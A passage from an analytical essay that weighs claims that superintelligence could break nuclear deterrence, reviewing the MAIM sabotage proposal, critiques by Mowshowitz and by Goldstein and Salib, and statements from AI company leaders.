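The comparison with the Spanish conquest of Mexico spread further than any technical detail. Aschenbrenner used it in his interview with Patel. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, quotes that sentence. The article treats it as "certainly possible" that superintelligence will produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command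 systems, but notes debate over when and how much superintelligence will change geopolitics.

The comparison to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs appears three times, but repeating it adds no evidence, and the history fits the nuclear claim badly. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital and killed hundreds of them. Hernán Cortés took the city the following year with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, after smallpox had weakened the defenders. The conquest shows that a small force with better technology, luck and cunning can bring down an empire, but the Aztecs could not destroy Spanish cities while they were losing. A nuclear-armed state that could strike back as hard as the Aztecs did in 1520 would still have a working deterrent.

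### Sabotage as the answer

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share Aschenbrenner's fear of a strategic monopoly but draw the opposite conclusion, and they cite his essays as an aggressive call to seize one. They also reject the Commission's Manhattan Project, which they describe as a plan to reach superintelligence, although the Commission itself recommended a project to reach AGI. They argue that satellites could easily spot such a project and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish it.

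Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project. They could begin with spying and covert interference with the training of new models, move on to cyberattacks, and finally attack data centres physically. To keep this from becoming a general war, governments would agree on clear steps of escalation and build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers.

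They support this with two cases from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with preventive war, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened. Israel did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons to respond with. The record suggests that governments consider preventive attacks much more often than they carry them out against strong opponents.

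Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. He argues that MAIM deters a government only if it believes that a rival takes superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it, and that the action would either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building a bomb, and the threshold for superintelligence is much less clear than a nuclear test. Mowshowitz also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project by some months. If each successful attack delayed the leader by three months, a rival would need eight to cancel a two-year lead.

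He accepts the nuclear claim in the same post, writing that sufficiently strong AI "would presumably be able to upend nuclear deterrence". He doesn't explain how in either the post or his earlier comment.

MAIM also relies on the nuclear weapons that superintelligence is supposed to defeat. A country that bombs another's data centres needs protection against retaliation, and for Russia or China that protection is largely nuclear. Mowshowitz notes that nuclear war would end everyone's AI projects, so the threat behind MAIM is real as long as the nuclear threat is. If one country could disarm the others, they could no longer safely attack its data centres. Sabotage is therefore useful only before the leader's new weapons are ready, in the same window that Aschenbrenner describes.

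### Replies on nuclear grounds

Goldstein and Salib wrote in March 2025 that nuclear deterrence was generally absent from discussions of military AGI, and named Aschenbrenner as one of the few who had addressed it explicitly. They judged his claim possible but "far from obvious", which is more sceptical than his "seems likely", though they didn't call it improbable.

Their main contribution is to show that the question matters whatever the answer is. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world", because its rivals can still protect their own territory. If AGI breaks deterrence, the only remaining nuclear power could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world, and the others would take desperate risks to prevent that. They conclude that a technology able to break deterrence threatens international security whoever wins the race.

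Aschenbrenner would dispute the last step, because he expects the United States to use its advantage to offer a fair settlement. But the dangerous countermeasures would begin before anyone won, when China could only guess at American intentions, so his reply applies better to the period after the race than to the race itself. Goldstein and Salib call for military and AI experts to work together to replace "idle speculations", and they count their own article among the analyses that need improving.

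*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a historical reason to take the claim seriously. Its author imagines that the United States had a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces became more varied and harder to destroy, and Soviet leaders would have been tempted to attack first. In reality, military technology advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its forces. The author fears that automated military research will advance too quickly for countries to do the same.

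The example explains well why speed matters, but it shows only that a government might be tempted to use its advantage, not that it would. The United States had a large nuclear advantage in the early 1950s and didn't use it. The example also concerns a rival with a single vulnerable type of force. Russia and China now have silos, mobile launchers and submarines, so disabling their forces would take leaps in several technologies.

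By 2026 the two sides had begun to answer each other. 80,000 Hours included the word "probably" in the title of its interview about AI not ending nuclear deterrence, and Pimpale published a detailed case that a counterforce strike could become practical. The two sides disagree more about cost, trust and the reliability of the whole plan than about what any one sensor can do. This debate is much better than the one in 2024, when supporters mostly inferred the nuclear result from the power of superintelligence and critics mostly worried about the tone.

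### Company leaders, and Aschenbrenner since

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, popularised the description of advanced AI as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Goldstein and Salib use it to explain why many leaders expect AGI to decide wars. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei urged democracies to use a lead in AI to gain military superiority and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. His proposal is close to Aschenbrenner's, but he claims only that AI could bring military dominance, not that it could disable rival nuclear forces.

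Amodei went further in another essay in January 2026, writing that he wasn't confident nuclear deterrence would hold against such a country of geniuses. He suggested it might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches, but he gave no timetable. A 2026 OpenAI paper also used missile submarines as an example of how faster research could upset military plans, without predicting when.

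Both companies have a commercial interest in people believing their technology is extremely powerful, but they also know better than most outsiders what their unreleased models can do. That knowledge does not make them authorities on the ocean or launch procedures, and Amodei's doubts are best read as a reason for governments to investigate.

According to Fortune, Aschenbrenner turned his essays into an investment thesis. He has become better known for his hedge fund than for military analysis. The fund gives him a public record on AI because its returns depend on whether companies keep buying chips and electricity on the scale he expected. Even high returns would not show whether anyone could find a Russian submarine under the Arctic ice.
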